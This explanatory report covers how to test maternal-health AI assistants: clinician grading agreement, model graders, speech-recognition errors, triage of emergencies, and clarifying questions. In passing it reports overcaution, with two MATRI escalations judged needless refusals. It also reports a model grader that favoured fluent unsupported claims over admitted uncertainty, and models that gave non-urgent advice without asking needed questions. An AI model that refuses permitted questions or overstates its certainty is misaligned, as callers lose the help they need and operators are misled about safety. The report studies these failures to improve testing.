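A kappa of 0.45 makes it hard to defend any pass mark. Suppose two clinicians each mark 6 answers in 100 as unsafe, but they agree on only 3 of these. Their kappa is then about 0.47, close to the MATRI figure. The assistant's unsafe rate is 3% if an answer counts as unsafe only when both clinicians mark it, 6% if one clinician grades alone, and 9% if either mark is enough. With a limit of 5%, the assistant passes under the first rule and fails under the other two, and many operators would not think to write down which rule they use.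 A claim that 99% of answers are safe would mean very little, because the clinicians disagree about 6% of them.

For critical errors, it is sensible to fail an answer if either grader objects. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* follows this rule, keeping the more severe label wherever two clinicians differed. The rule will fail some good answers, but rewriting a good answer is better than playing a bad one to thousands of women.

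Operators can also get clinicians to agree more often by asking narrower questions. "Does the answer tell the patient to be seen today?" leaves less room for disagreement than a request to rate the answer's correctness from 1 to 3. In *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026), two people sorted parts of recorded medical conversations into set categories and reached a kappa of about 0.7 in each of English, Hindi and Telugu. However, that task is easier than judging medical advice, and the test covered only ten conversations per language.

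If clinicians still disagree after discussing an answer, the guidelines may be unclear, and the operator can ask for a ruling. Until the operator gets one, the assistant should send callers with that question to a person instead of answering it.

### When a model grader can take over

Rutunda and colleagues paid their doctors $9.17 for each assessment. At that price, having two doctors grade each of 3,000 answers would cost about $55,000, which a national programme could afford once but not continuously. The researchers estimate that if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 CHWs asked one question every working day, checking the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the price per assessment. An operator also needs to repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the documents, so it has good reason to want an automatic grader.

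Language models tend to favour their own writing, so the MATRI team chose Gemini Pro to grade answers written by a different company's model. The live service later began composing answers with another Gemini model, so using Gemini Pro as the grader would no longer offer that protection. The team started with four criteria: correctness, completeness, clarity and cultural fit. Experts kept commenting on problems that fitted none of them, so the team expanded the list to 13. The additions covered unnecessary information, flagging emergencies, admitting uncertainty, off-topic questions, answering in the user's language, tone, response to a crisis, banned content and overall compliance with the safety rules. Scores on each criterion ran from 1 (excellent) to 3 (problematic).

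In early versions, the grader agreed with the experts only 68.3% of the time. It gave low marks to answers that said "I don't know" and high marks to fluent but unsupported claims. It also marked advice from Indian guidelines as wrong, apparently because it was comparing the advice with its training data. An operator that relied on this grader would have tuned its assistant to make unsupported claims instead of admitting uncertainty, and to disregard the health ministry's advice.

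The fix was to show the grader the passages the assistant had retrieved and tell it to judge whether they supported each claim, instead of relying on its own knowledge. According to Jha and colleagues, this brought the grader much closer to what the experts wanted. But it doesn't help much with omissions. If the search missed the passage about danger signs, the grader won't have it either, and an answer without the warning will look fully supported.

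The team then used the grader to compare four versions of the assistant, with and without retrieval and with and without the safety triage that sends urgent messages to expert-written replies. These are average scores on the 781 questions, and lower is better:

| Version | Correctness | Completeness | Flagging emergencies | Admitting uncertainty | Matching the user's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
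| Neither | 1.52 | 1.63 | 1.20 | 1.39 | 1.24 |
| Triage only | 1.46 | 1.67 | 1.14 | 1.32 | 1.83 |
| Retrieval only | 1.57 | 1.71 | 1.22 | 1.42 | 1.24 |
| Both | 1.39 | 1.74 | 1.12 | 1.23 | 1.31 |

The version with both safeguards scored highest for correctness and for flagging emergencies, but lowest for completeness. An operator that chose by completeness alone would have launched the model with no safeguards. The language scores exposed an oversight by the team, which had written the expert replies only in English.

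Comparisons between the versions with and without retrieval are less reliable than they appear in the table. The grader had guideline passages only for the versions that retrieved them, so it must have judged the others from its own knowledge, which had caused errors before. The comparison between "Retrieval only" and "Both" does not have this problem.

On correctness, the grader's weighted kappa with the experts was 0.31, against 0.45 between the experts themselves. Jha and colleagues point out that its marks were within half a point of the experts' average for 81% of answers, and that the figure was 78% when they compared each expert with her colleagues. Both findings can be true if most answers are good. The grader would then be close to the experts on nearly all answers but could still be poor at identifying the few bad ones, which grading is meant to find.

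With 59 answers, the difference between 0.31 and 0.45 is well within the spread between pairs of experts. The comparison also helps the grader by using an average of several experts, which is steadier than one expert's opinion, but the team had to convert the experts' four-point scale to the grader's three points, which probably hurt it. A larger problem is that the experts scored severity of harm and the grader did not, so nobody measured whether the grader could recognise a dangerous answer. The 59 answers were also all informational and excluded the replies written for emergencies.

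Gemini Pro has since fallen well behind the best models, and a current one would probably be more accurate on Indian guidelines. The operator still has to test its grader in its own language and against its own guidelines. It could, for example, take answers that clinicians have passed, delete the line that sends the woman to a clinic, and count how many of the altered answers the grader rejects. If the grader passes even a few in a hundred, clinicians should go on reading every answer to a question that involves a danger sign. A panel of several model graders, as *No-Harm-Jury* proposes, may catch more, but not if all of them were trained on the same foreign guidelines.

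### Grading one answer

Suppose a caller says she gave birth nine days ago and has had a fever since last night. The assistant tells her fever after birth can have several causes, such as swollen breasts or an infection. It advises her to rest, drink plenty of water, keep breastfeeding and keep any stitches clean. It adds that a health worker can examine her if she is worried.

The answer is true and kindly put, but it should have told her to go to a clinic that day. Fever after birth can be the first sign of a womb infection, which can spread to the blood and kill within days. MATRI's rules require same-day care when a woman who has given birth reports a fever with a painful breast, or a wound that smells or oozes. A caller who mentions only the fever should not be treated as less urgent just because she has given less information.

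On MATRI's 13 criteria, a grader might reasonably give this answer a 1 on ten, a 2 for completeness, and a 3 for both flagging emergencies and following the safety rules. The average is 1.38, which looks respectable. On the experts' harm scale, the same answer gets the worst grade, because a user who followed it could miss an emergency. It is also what the experts call a "safety breach", an answer that should have sent the user to care and did not. The operator should fail it for that alone, whatever it scored for tone.

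The harsher grade should stand, though a second clinician might be more lenient because the answer mentions infection and a health worker. The answer suggests a visit only if the woman is worried, right after giving her a reason not to be. If she would otherwise have gone to the clinic that afternoon, the call has left her worse off.

The guidelines support every claim in this answer, so a model grader that checks only for that support would pass it. The grader needs a separate question about what is missing. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) describes a grader that only looks for harmful omissions, rates the harm of each and gives its confidence. It is instructed to find even the smallest omission that could do slight harm, so it will probably find one in most short answers. That is tolerable if the operator sends only the serious omissions to a clinician.

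A checklist for each question is more precise. In its review of earlier work, *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that criteria written for the particular question do better than general ones. It also leaves open whether a model can match skilled clinicians in judging if an answer is complete. For the fever question, clinicians could write the list in a few minutes:

- tells her to be seen today
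- gives the signs that mean she should go immediately, such as heavy bleeding, severe belly pain or difficulty breathing
- says nothing that suggests waiting

The fluent answer fails the first two items and arguably the third. Three or four short sentences could meet all of them, and the instruction to go today should come first in case she hears nothing else.

### Running the assistant in silence

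A set of questions with written answers leaves out most of what happens in a live service. A silent trial comes closer to live use without putting anyone at risk. The assistant receives real cases as they arrive, and the team records its output without showing it to the people giving or receiving care. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials to show how a model behaves when real cases differ from its training data. Hospitals already use them. One British evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, hid an AI system's output from radiologists and used the results to adjust its settings and prepare the safety documents. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a review that found no formal guidance for silent trials and wide variation in terms and reporting.

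The closest example to a health line is in Rwanda. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a study due to record 800 consultations between community health workers (CHWs) and patients in two districts from July 2025. Software transcribes each recording and translates it into English. GPT-4 then decides whether to refer the patient to a health centre, lists five possible diagnoses and proposes a plan. The CHW gives her usual care throughout.

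Twelve general practitioners, in panels of three, judge each case from the transcript. The main outcome is how often the CHW and the model each make the right referral decision. CHWs follow up with patients after 5 days, and again after 14 if they have not recovered, so the panels can reconsider each decision once they know what happened. This is an advantage over grading collected questions, where nobody learns how the patient fared.

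The trial excludes patients who need emergency care and women who come for routine antenatal visits, so it will provide little evidence about the calls that worry an operator most. PATH, the health organisation leading the trial, says in *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) that the trial will show how models perform when prompted in languages such as Kinyarwanda. But under the published protocol the model reads an English translation, so the trial can't show how well the model handles Kinyarwanda. PATH expected results in September 2025 and the protocol listed December, but the team does not appear to have published any.

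An operator could run its own silent trial behind a staffed helpdesk. A nurse answers each caller as usual while the assistant drafts an answer in the background, and clinicians later grade both without knowing which is which. Because the assistant can't ask its own follow-up questions, the test partly measures how well the nurse asked hers. The operator also has to decide in advance what happens when the assistant flags an emergency that the nurse missed, because a caller could die a preventable death if nobody reads the output for a month. A clinician who isn't taking calls should therefore read any urgent flags the same day and ring the caller back, even though the trial is then no longer completely silent.

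The Rwandan team also has Kinyarwanda speakers check a random 20% of recordings against the machine's transcripts. If the error rate is 15% or more, a committee reviews whether data collection should continue. A transcript well under that limit can still have the wrong word for the symptom.

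## Testing the voice chain from spoken question to spoken answer

An assistant can pass every test on typed questions and still fail callers, because it answers a transcript of what the caller said, and she acts on what she hears and remembers of the reply.

Developers usually judge a transcript by its word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) ÷ N

*N* is the number of words the caller spoke, *S* is the number the software replaced with other words, *D* is the number it left out, and *I* is the number it added. The rate can go above 100% if the software adds enough words.

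*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) found that word error rate was a poor guide to how much an error mattered to clinicians. Suppose a caller says, "My baby is eight days old and I have no fever, but there is some extra bleeding since last night." If the software writes "there isn't" instead of "there is", a swap taken from that paper, it has made one mistake in 20 words. Most developers would be pleased with the resulting error rate of 5%, but the transcript now says there is no extra bleeding. If the software instead gets every word right but spells ten of them differently from the reference transcript, the rate is 50%, even though the meaning is intact.

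### From the caller's words to the transcript

Mustafa, Ammara and colleagues (2025), in *System X*, ran into both problems at a Pakistani hospital, where doctors and nurses used a smartphone to dictate maternity records in Urdu mixed with English. The software wrote Urdu in Latin letters, for which there is no standard spelling. People may write the word for "do" as *kertay*, *krte*, *krtay* or *krty*, and every mismatch counted as an error. The software also repeated whole phrases. The word error rate across 297 patients was 32%. It fell to 16.2% when the team removed the repetitions, which had caused no errors in the finished records.

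A language model turned the transcripts into records and filled in 96.2% of the fields correctly. Some mistakes were easy for a doctor to spot, such as "Duplascon" for the drug Duphaston. But a senior gynaecologist judged that up to 2.5% of fields had errors that nobody could find without the original recording, such as recording two earlier abortions instead of one. The team piloted the system with doctors and nurses because unskilled birth attendants could not check its output. The doctors and nurses could also answer on-screen questions about doubtful words before the system saved the record, which a caller with a basic phone cannot do.

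Background noise was among the staff's main complaints. *Beyond WER* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect by adding noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations in English and keeping everything else the same. A language model wrote a clinical note from each transcript, and another model compared the note with facts that doctors had checked. Mild, steady noise raised the word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but doubled the share of notes with a high-risk error, from 13.6% to 27.2%. When the added noise was other people's speech, 66.9% of the notes had such an error even at the lowest volume tested.

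In their examples, the software changed two hours of pain to two days, and "did not see a rash" to "saw a rash". Background noise led it to add a line about taking metformin, a diabetes drug, to the words of a patient with an aching ankle. The consultations lasted about eleven minutes on average, which gave the software more chances to make mistakes than a short question to a health line would. But a woman calling from a crowded house is closer to the worst of these conditions than to the mildest.

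*Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Hippocratic AI, which makes voice agents for health care, found that ordinary speech software got 2.4% of one-word replies wrong, confusing "no" with "now" or "five" with "fine". An assistant that checks for danger signs may ask five questions in a row that call for one-word replies. If the errors are independent, about one call in nine will then contain at least one. The company cut the error rate to 0.2% by having a second model use the conversation to choose among similar-sounding words. This adds only a tenth of a second, though the figures are the company's own, for its own product.

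A model that lacks the local vocabulary can misinterpret even a perfect transcript. In Pakistan, people often say "sugar" to mean diabetes, so the hospital team had to give its model a dictionary of such terms. ASHABot also misrecognized some spoken questions.

### Languages with little recorded speech

*Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (Moore, Asare and colleagues, 2026) tested speech recognition in three Ghanaian languages. Single-language models had word error rates of 56% to 64% on recordings about adolescent health. The team then adapted a small multilingual model using about 90,000 recordings of the Bible, the largest transcribed source in these languages, and tested it on health recordings it had not been trained on.

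| Language | Word error rate before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Twi | 106.6% | 95.1% |
| Dagbani | 99.1% | 88.1% |
| Ewe | 109.3% | 64.8% |

The adaptation helped in every language, especially in Ewe, but none of the transcripts were accurate enough to run a health line on. Spelling differences may account for some of the errors but are unlikely to explain most of them. The Bible contains little about contraception or infections, and people often discuss these subjects with euphemisms that no medical text contains. Moore and colleagues conclude that they needed checked recordings about health more than computing power or better models.

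The Pakistani team had an easier start because its base model already knew some Urdu. Training on about 16 minutes of speech from eight patients' consultations reduced the word error rate from 45.7% to 16.4%, although the raw rate in daily use was twice that. An operator should therefore find out early whether its base model already knows some of the language it needs. Many African languages will be in the harder position, since Imam and colleagues found that 18 of the 74 collections they reviewed held less than ten hours of speech. Most of the studies they read also reported word error rates without any measure suited to tonal languages, in which a change of pitch can turn one word into another.

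Some services get round a model's weakness in a language by translating the question into English and the answer back, but each translation can introduce errors. A trial of KasaHealth, a voice application that answers young Ghanaians' questions about sexual and reproductive health, shows that users' ratings of answers can miss these errors. The application uses its developers' existing speech models, so the trial did not test the adapted one. Fifty people tried it over five days in May 2026, and users gave a thumbs-up to all 26 of the health answers they rated. But when users reviewed translations, they flagged 29, 18 of them simply because the translation was bad. They also came across English health terms with no local equivalent.

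The perfect score is weak evidence, because there were only 26 answers and no clinician graded them. By the 3/*n* rule, 26 approvals out of 26 are compatible with a true disapproval rate as high as about one in nine. Only one of the answers was in Ewe, the language whose translations drew the most complaints.

### Why good components can make a poor system

The strongest evidence against simply joining the best speech recogniser to the best language model comes from *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026), which describes a Hindi voice agent that enrols mothers in a health programme by phone. Dalmia, Midha and Doshi built the agent with ARMMAN, a nonprofit that runs large mobile health programmes for mothers and children in India, and are piloting it in rural Maharashtra. The agent fills in a form and gives no medical advice, but its results show how reliably software can capture what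 a woman says, which a health line has to do before it can advise her.

After each answer, speech software produces a transcript and a language model picks out the facts, such as the month of pregnancy. Fixed rules then check each value; for example, a phone number must have ten digits and a child's date of birth must be in the past. If a value fails, the agent asks again. The rules also determine the next question, which a second language model puts into words and a synthetic voice reads out.

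To test the parts of the voice chain, five women recorded scripted answers in quiet conditions, in noise, at different distances from the microphone and at different speeds. The team combined the 380 recordings into 960 simulated calls. It measured each of five speech recognisers twice, first by word error rate and then after a language model had set aside differences that kept the meaning or were between words that sounded alike.

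| Speech recogniser | Word error rate | Rate without those differences |
|---|---|---|
| Nova-3 | 82.6% | 10.4% |
| Scribe v2 | 83.5% | 6.2% |
| Chirp 3 | 98.1% | 5.5% |
| Saaras v3 | 100.7% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o-transcribe | 101.2% | 12.7% |

All five look useless by word error rate, with Nova-3 the best, but most are fairly good by the second measure, where Nova-3 is the second worst. The second measure has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the ranking of those with close scores is uncertain, but the difference between the two measures is far too large to be chance.

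The team then paired three of the recognisers with eleven language models and counted how many fields of the form were right at the end of a call. With correct transcripts, the models got between 92.8% and 100% of fields right. With transcripts of real speech, the median loss was between 7 and 14 percentage points, depending on the recogniser. The largest loss was about 41 points, when the language model GLM-5.1 worked from Scribe v2's transcripts. GLM-5.1 lost only about 9 points with Saaras v3, and the other models did well with Scribe v2, so testing the recogniser and the language model separately could not have predicted this failure.

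GPT-5.5 picked out facts from correct transcripts most accurately, getting 99.8% of turns right. But with Scribe v2's transcripts, it came tenth out of eleven on completed forms. Mistral Medium 3.5, which had completed the fewest fields from correct transcripts, came sixth.

The rules corrected many of the models' errors. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, got 96.0% of turns right but completed 100% of fields from correct transcripts, because all its errors were numbers returned as text, which the rules converted. On a health line, a rule can reject a pregnancy of 14 months but cannot detect a wrong number that is plausible.

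For the live agent, the team chose Scribe v2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which together got 92.5% of fields right. Gemini Pro did slightly better but was too slow for a phone call. An error rate of about one field in thirteen may be acceptable on an enrolment form, since someone can correct a misspelt name later. It would be much too high if an incorrect field determined whether a woman went to hospital.

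Real calls are probably harder than this test. The women gave complete, scripted answers, and each call had only one difficulty at a time. The recordings also captured 16,000 sound samples a second, while the phone connection carries 8,000, so callers' speech reaches the software with less detail. Two of FormBharo's design choices would also need to change on a health line. If the agent cannot get a valid answer to certain questions after several attempts, it ends the call, whereas a health line should transfer the woman to a human. The tests also mark a reply as wrong if it repeats the caller's answer back to her. Skipping this repetition makes a long form quicker to complete, but Dalmia and colleagues say that wider use requires ways to confirm or correct what the agent has recorded.

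### Hearing and remembering the answer

The FormBharo tests did not cover the quality of the synthetic voice. In Ghana, 58% of KasaHealth's users rated the voice good or excellent, while 72% rated the translations that highly. The main fault was that the Twi voice stretched vowels, turning "anaa" into "anaaaaa". Listeners can overlook this in a greeting, but a distorted dose or medicine name could do harm. The simplest test is to play each answer over a basic phone to someone who has not seen the text and ask them to repeat it.

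Poor phone lines make spoken advice harder to follow. *Mobile-Based Nutrition Counseling and Unconditional Cash Transfers* describes a project that sent voice messages to mothers in Bangladesh. About a third of the women had trouble hearing because of the network, and 263 of 275 did not know how to replay a message. If an answer opens with reassurance and ends with a warning, a woman whose call drops halfway hears only the reassurance. An operator can check for this by cutting off its recorded answers after five, ten and fifteen seconds and asking a clinician whether the part a caller would hear is safe on its own.

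Women who hear the whole message may still not remember it. Most of the mothers in Bangladesh said they had no difficulty understanding the messages. Kilkari's listeners in rural central India also found its calls easy to follow, but *Another voice in the crowd* reports that their recall was vague. *Implementing health communication tools at scale* covers mothers in Bihar who had heard audio recordings at village health sessions. When researchers asked them which topics had come up in the previous three months, 41.3% remembered feeding a baby solid food as well as milk, and 5.7% remembered treating diarrhoea. Among mothers who had not heard the recordings, the figures were 26.1% and 0.3%. The recordings seem to have helped, but fewer than half of the women who heard them recalled any given topic.

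A caller with an urgent question of her own will probably remember the answer better, and she may need it for only an hour or two. Even so, an operator should not rely on callers saying they understood.

Clinicians have a better check, teach-back, in which patients explain in their own words what they have heard. One doctor in *Expert recommendations on sharing medical information with patients* described telling a man with diabetes to add a second medicine. The man stopped taking the first one, and neither of them realised the mistake for three months. Teach-back might have revealed the misunderstanding before he left. The same doctor warned that it can sound condescending, and another guessed that only about a fifth of doctors use it.

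Studies disagree about how much teach-back helps. *Using the teach-back method to improve postpartum maternal-infant health* studied the participants most like the callers, 258 women with limited maternal health literacy who gave birth at a hospital in Anhui, China. It found that women who received teach-back as well as the usual teaching were more likely to breastfeed exclusively and to attend their check-up 42 days after the birth. They also had an extra session with staff, which may explain some of the difference. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* found that teach-back most consistently improved knowledge and self-care. But *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* cites a pooled analysis of studies in adults that found no consistent effect on knowledge and only weak evidence that people followed advice better.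 In *The Use of Teach Back at Hospital Discharge to Support Self-Management*, stroke patients felt they understood their treatment better but knew no more about their new medicines.

An operator testing its assistant can largely set this disagreement aside. The trials measure whether teach-back changes what patients know and do in the following weeks. The operator only needs to find out whether a woman can say what she should do now, and the most direct way is to ask her.

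### Testing whole calls

The following procedure combines these methods. No study has tried all of it on a health line.

1. Record women like the callers, on basic phones, over the real network and in the places they would call from. An interviewer should describe a situation aloud or show a picture, and let each woman put the question in her own words. A script would exclude women who cannot read and remove the local expressions that cause trouble.
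2. Have native speakers listen to the recordings and mark every place where the software changed the meaning.
3. Put each question through the assistant twice, once with a correct transcript and once with the software's own, and keep the model and instructions the same. If only the second answer is unsafe, the fault lies in the transcript or in how the model handles it.
4. Run full calls in which the assistant reads critical facts back to the caller before it answers.
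5. At the end of each call, ask the woman what she will do next.

For the second step, Ellis and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask whether the error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition if they had read only the transcript. Two clinicians did this for 298 patient utterances, some from real phone calls after cataract surgery, and rated the clinical impact of each error as none, minimal or significant. They gave the same rating 79% of the time (a kappa of 0.54), and most disagreements were over whether the impact was minimal or none. A model grader tuned on their ratings matched the final verdict in 90% of 50 test cases, compared with 94% for one clinician and 80% for the other. All the speech was in English, so a grader for Hindi or Hausa would need its own ratings.

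Automatic scores that concentrate on medical words are cheaper but more easily give misleading results. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) counts errors only on a fixed list of 19,373 medicines, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury, because a transcript can be 95% correct and still name the wrong drug. Such a list would catch "Duplascon" but not a missing "not". The measure in the FormBharo tests ignores differences between words that sound alike, which is right for "Lakshmi" and "Laxmi" but could also hide an error such as "now" for "no". Operators should therefore count changes to negations, numbers, lengths of time and medicines separately, along with any confusion over whether the mother or the baby is ill. They should pay most attention to changes that make a case look less urgent.

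Reading facts back takes time, and on a shared phone someone else may be listening. So the assistant should repeat only what would change its advice, usually the main symptom, how long it has lasted, and the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. When it is unsure of a word, it should ask about that word, as Hippocratic AI's system does, instead of saying "please repeat". Some callers will agree with whatever the assistant says. An operator can measure this in supervised sessions by reading a wrong fact back to some of the women, counting how many object, and correcting the error before they leave.

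Teach-back questions need careful wording. "What did I just tell you?" sounds like an exam. It is better to say "I want to be sure I explained this clearly. What will you do when we finish this call?" because this makes the assistant responsible for being clear and asks about the action that matters. A reply such as "I understood everything" should not count as a pass.

### Nine months or five

Many warnings depend on the stage of pregnancy, so a single wrong number can lead to the wrong warning. Suppose a woman says, "I am nine months pregnant and the baby has hardly moved since yesterday." On a bad line, the software transcribes "nine" as "five". The word error rate for her sentence is under 8%, and a rule that accepts any month from one to nine doesn't catch the mistake.

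The assistant finds guidance on the fifth month and tells her that many women have only just begun to feel the baby at this stage, that a quiet day is common, and that she can mention it at her next check-up. This is reasonable for many women at five months, but at nine months a baby who moves much less than usual may be in danger, and the mother should go to a clinic the same day.

A clinician who graded the answer against the transcript would pass it, and so would a model grader that checked it against the guidelines. Teach-back would not reveal the error either, because the woman would say she was going to wait for her next check-up, as the assistant had told her to.

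Reading the facts back could catch the mistake: "You are five months pregnant, and your baby is moving less than usual. Is that right?" The software may write "now" if she says "no", so the assistant should not depend on her spoken answer alone. It could ask her to press the number of months on her keypad, since many women who cannot read can still dial a number. If her answers conflict, the assistant should follow the advice for the later month. A woman at five months might make an unnecessary journey, but that is a much smaller harm than keeping a woman at nine months at home.

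Once it has the right month, the assistant can begin with the instruction: "Go to the clinic today. A nurse needs to check your baby." Then it asks her what she will do. If she says she will lie down and see how things are tomorrow, it should repeat the instruction and ask again. During testing, a person should listen to her replies, because the software that turned "nine" into "five" also transcribes them.

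## Testing whether emergencies are recognised

Transcribing "the baby has hardly moved since yesterday" correctly helps only if the assistant treats the call as urgent. An operator has to test this decision separately from the quality of ordinary answers, because urgent calls are rare and barely affect the average score. Most changes that reduce missed emergencies also increase false alarms, where the assistant treats a routine call as urgent, and vice versa.

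### How the layers of triage work

Fixed rules can detect danger signs that the caller names outright. MATRI, the WhatsApp assistant for mothers in India, looks for phrases such as "heavy bleeding" and "seizure" and sends an expert-written reply when it finds one. Such rules work the same way every time and a clinician can read them, but they depend on exact words. Jha and colleagues explain that MATRI ignores a phrase if a word like "no" or "without" appears in the 50 characters before it, so that "I have no heavy bleeding" does not raise an alarm. The same rule would also prevent an alarm for "There is no doctor here and I have heavy bleeding". Another layer would probably catch this sentence, but an operator should include similar sentences in its test.

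Indirect descriptions need a different method. A mother might say her baby sleeps all day and hardly cries, without naming a danger sign, so software converts her message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and scores how close it is to each of MATRI's 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms. A score of 0.50 or more counts as an immediate emergency, and a score between 0.30 and 0.50 as a same-day case. Lower cut-offs would catch more emergencies but raise more false alarms.

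Urgency also depends on the stage of pregnancy or the age of the child. A fever is an emergency in a newborn but usually not in an older child. MATRI treats a user as pregnant unless her message or record shows otherwise, so it could apply the wrong rules to a woman who reports a fever without mentioning that she gave birth last week. A phone line can avoid this by asking every caller whether she is pregnant, has recently given birth or is calling about a baby.

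The last layer works after the language model has written its answer. MATRI requires the model to start its reply with a label (emergency, same-day or routine), and software acts on the label before the user sees anything. This can catch emergencies that no rule or description anticipated. But clinicians can't inspect the model's judgement as they can a rule, and that judgement may change whenever the model changes.

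In *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) describe a system that leaves more of the decision to clinicians. They built it for Noora Health, a nonprofit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp. At first, a language model decided whether each message was urgent by comparing it with a list of danger signs. In the new version, the model only picks out symptoms and details such as the stage of pregnancy, using a vocabulary of 745 everyday phrasings for 184 symptoms. Rules written by clinicians then determine whether the message is urgent. For example, under these rules, burning urination in pregnancy is urgent only if the woman also has a fever.

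On 427 real messages, the share of emergencies caught rose from 56.5% to 81.0%. Most of the improvement appears to have come from the rules. A model that was given the same rules but made the decision itself caught 83.7%, a difference well within chance. The new design's advantage is that the team can trace each mistake. The system missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 because the relevant rule covered only women already enrolled as high-risk. Clinicians can widen such a rule themselves, and they have added 48 others since the system went live in June 2026.

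### What MATRI's triage test found

MATRI's partners wrote 150 patient profiles and assigned each a level of urgency. The team turned the profiles into questions in English, Hindi and Assamese, which gave 450 evaluations. Of these, 270 used urgent profiles, half of them immediate emergencies and half same-day cases.

The assistant escalated 239 of the 270 urgent cases, a recall of 88.5%. It also raised 24 false alarms among the 180 routine cases, so 90.9% of its alarms were for urgent cases (its precision). Recall was highest in English (91.1%) and lowest in Assamese (85.6%). Recall was 97% for immediate emergencies and 80% for same-day cases.

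The 97% is less reassuring than it looks, because it includes 14 women whom the assistant told to seek care that day when they needed it at once. MATRI gave the right level of urgency in only 117 of the 135 immediate emergencies, or 87%. The opposite error was far more common. The published accuracy figures imply that about 82 of the 135 same-day cases got the reply meant for immediate emergencies. MATRI was therefore much better at detecting a problem than at judging how soon the woman had to act, which matters a great deal to someone who would have to hire a car at night.

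Of the 263 escalations, 160 came only from the check made after the answer was composed. Even if all the other 103 were correct, the rules and description matching alone would have caught at most 38% of the urgent cases. The good result therefore depends mostly on the language model, and an operator that switches to another model can't assume the result will hold.

The questions also contained no speech errors, which made the test easier in that respect than real use. The 450 evaluations covered only 150 different cases. MATRI caught all 45 immediate emergencies in English, but with so few cases the true miss rate could still be as high as about one in 15.

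Of MATRI's 781 questions from real users, 17 triggered an expert-written reply. Three experts reviewed those 17 decisions and judged 15 correct, including all four emergency escalations, and the other two needless refusals. This is useful evidence about false alarms but not about missed emergencies, because any missed emergencies would be among the other 764 questions, which this review did not cover.

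To count those as well, clinicians have to label every question without seeing what the assistant decided. Noora did this with 769 real messages, including the 427 in its test. Two clinicians labelled each message separately and agreed on 83% of them (kappa 0.63). Where they differed, the senior clinician's label was used, so for about one message in six, recall partly measures whether the system agrees with the senior clinician.

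### When few calls are urgent

Sixty per cent of the cases in MATRI's test were urgent. On a real health line, the share will be much lower, and precision will fall with it:

precision = (*r* × *p*) ÷ (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of calls that are urgent, *r* is recall and *f* is the share of routine calls that raise an alarm. Suppose 2% of 10,000 calls are urgent. At MATRI's rates, the assistant catches 177 of the 200 urgent calls and misses 23. It also raises false alarms on about 1,307 of the 9,800 routine calls (13.3%). Only about one alarm in eight is for an urgent call, even though the assistant's recall and false-alarm rate are unchanged.

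| Share of calls that are urgent | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 177 | 23 | 1,307 | 12% |
| 5% | 443 | 57 | 1,267 | 26% |
| 15% | 1,328 | 172 | 1,133 | 54% |
| 60% (as in the test) | 5,311 | 689 | 533 | 91% |

When emergencies are rare, an assistant can also look safer than it is. In the 2% case, only about one unflagged call in 370 is a missed emergency. A clinician could read a hundred unflagged calls, find nothing wrong and conclude that the triage works, even though it misses more than a tenth of emergencies.

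False alarm rates can also differ between a test and real use. At the test's rate of 13.3%, MATRI's 781 real questions would have produced about 100 false alarms, but only 17 triggered an expert-written reply of any kind. Ordinary questions about food or vaccines may be easier to recognise as routine than the routine cases in the test. The triage may also have missed urgent questions because they were short and vague.

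Noora's figures show a similar gap. In its test, the system flagged roughly 26% of the routine messages. In live use, it flagged only 18.7% of all 152,421 messages, including urgent ones, so the test messages must have been harder than usual. Nurses marked 17.8% of the live flags as false alarms. If they were right, about 15% of all messages were real emergencies, far more than the 2% in the example. The share may be high partly because Noora's users are families who have recently been in hospital, some with high-risk pregnancies or a baby just out of special care. Its nurses also work under time pressure and may leave some false alarms unmarked, which would inflate the estimate. An operator should therefore estimate its own share of urgent calls by having clinicians label a random sample from a helpdesk that serves similar callers.

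### When the caller says too little

A message such as "My head hurts, what should I take?" contains almost no information useful for triage. Noora's nurses ask for missing details, but its triage system does not. *Building a Maternal Health Chatbot* (Xu, Jha and Gottron) describes clarifying questions for MATRI as still under development.

Language models rarely ask patients questions unless the operator makes them. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on English-language cases in which the patient reveals more with each message. The models asked a question in only 19% of responses where that was the right next step. A short instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action raised this to 33.5%. When the models failed to ask, they most often advised a non-urgent visit to a doctor. GPT-5.5 helped to write the cases and also classified the responses, so the exact percentages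 are open to doubt, but the failure is too common to be explained by scoring errors alone.

One of their example responses would be especially unhelpful on the phone. When told only "I feel dizzy", ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice on resting at home, then a long list of emergency signs, and only then asked its questions. A caller would have to remember all of this while working out which parts applied to her.

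A health line should instead ask about one danger sign at a time, starting with the most serious. If a pregnant woman reports a headache, it could ask whether her sight is blurred, then whether her face or hands are swollen. As soon as she answers "yes", it should stop asking questions and tell her to get care. Because the call may drop before she answers, the assistant should play its short recorded warning about headache and blurred sight before the first question. She should also be able to answer on the keypad, since software can mishear a one-word reply.

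Open invitations to "tell me more" may not be enough to elicit missing symptoms. In the British experiment by Bean and colleagues, users mentioned further symptoms in only seven of the 16 conversations that began with an incomplete message, either because the model asked or without prompting.

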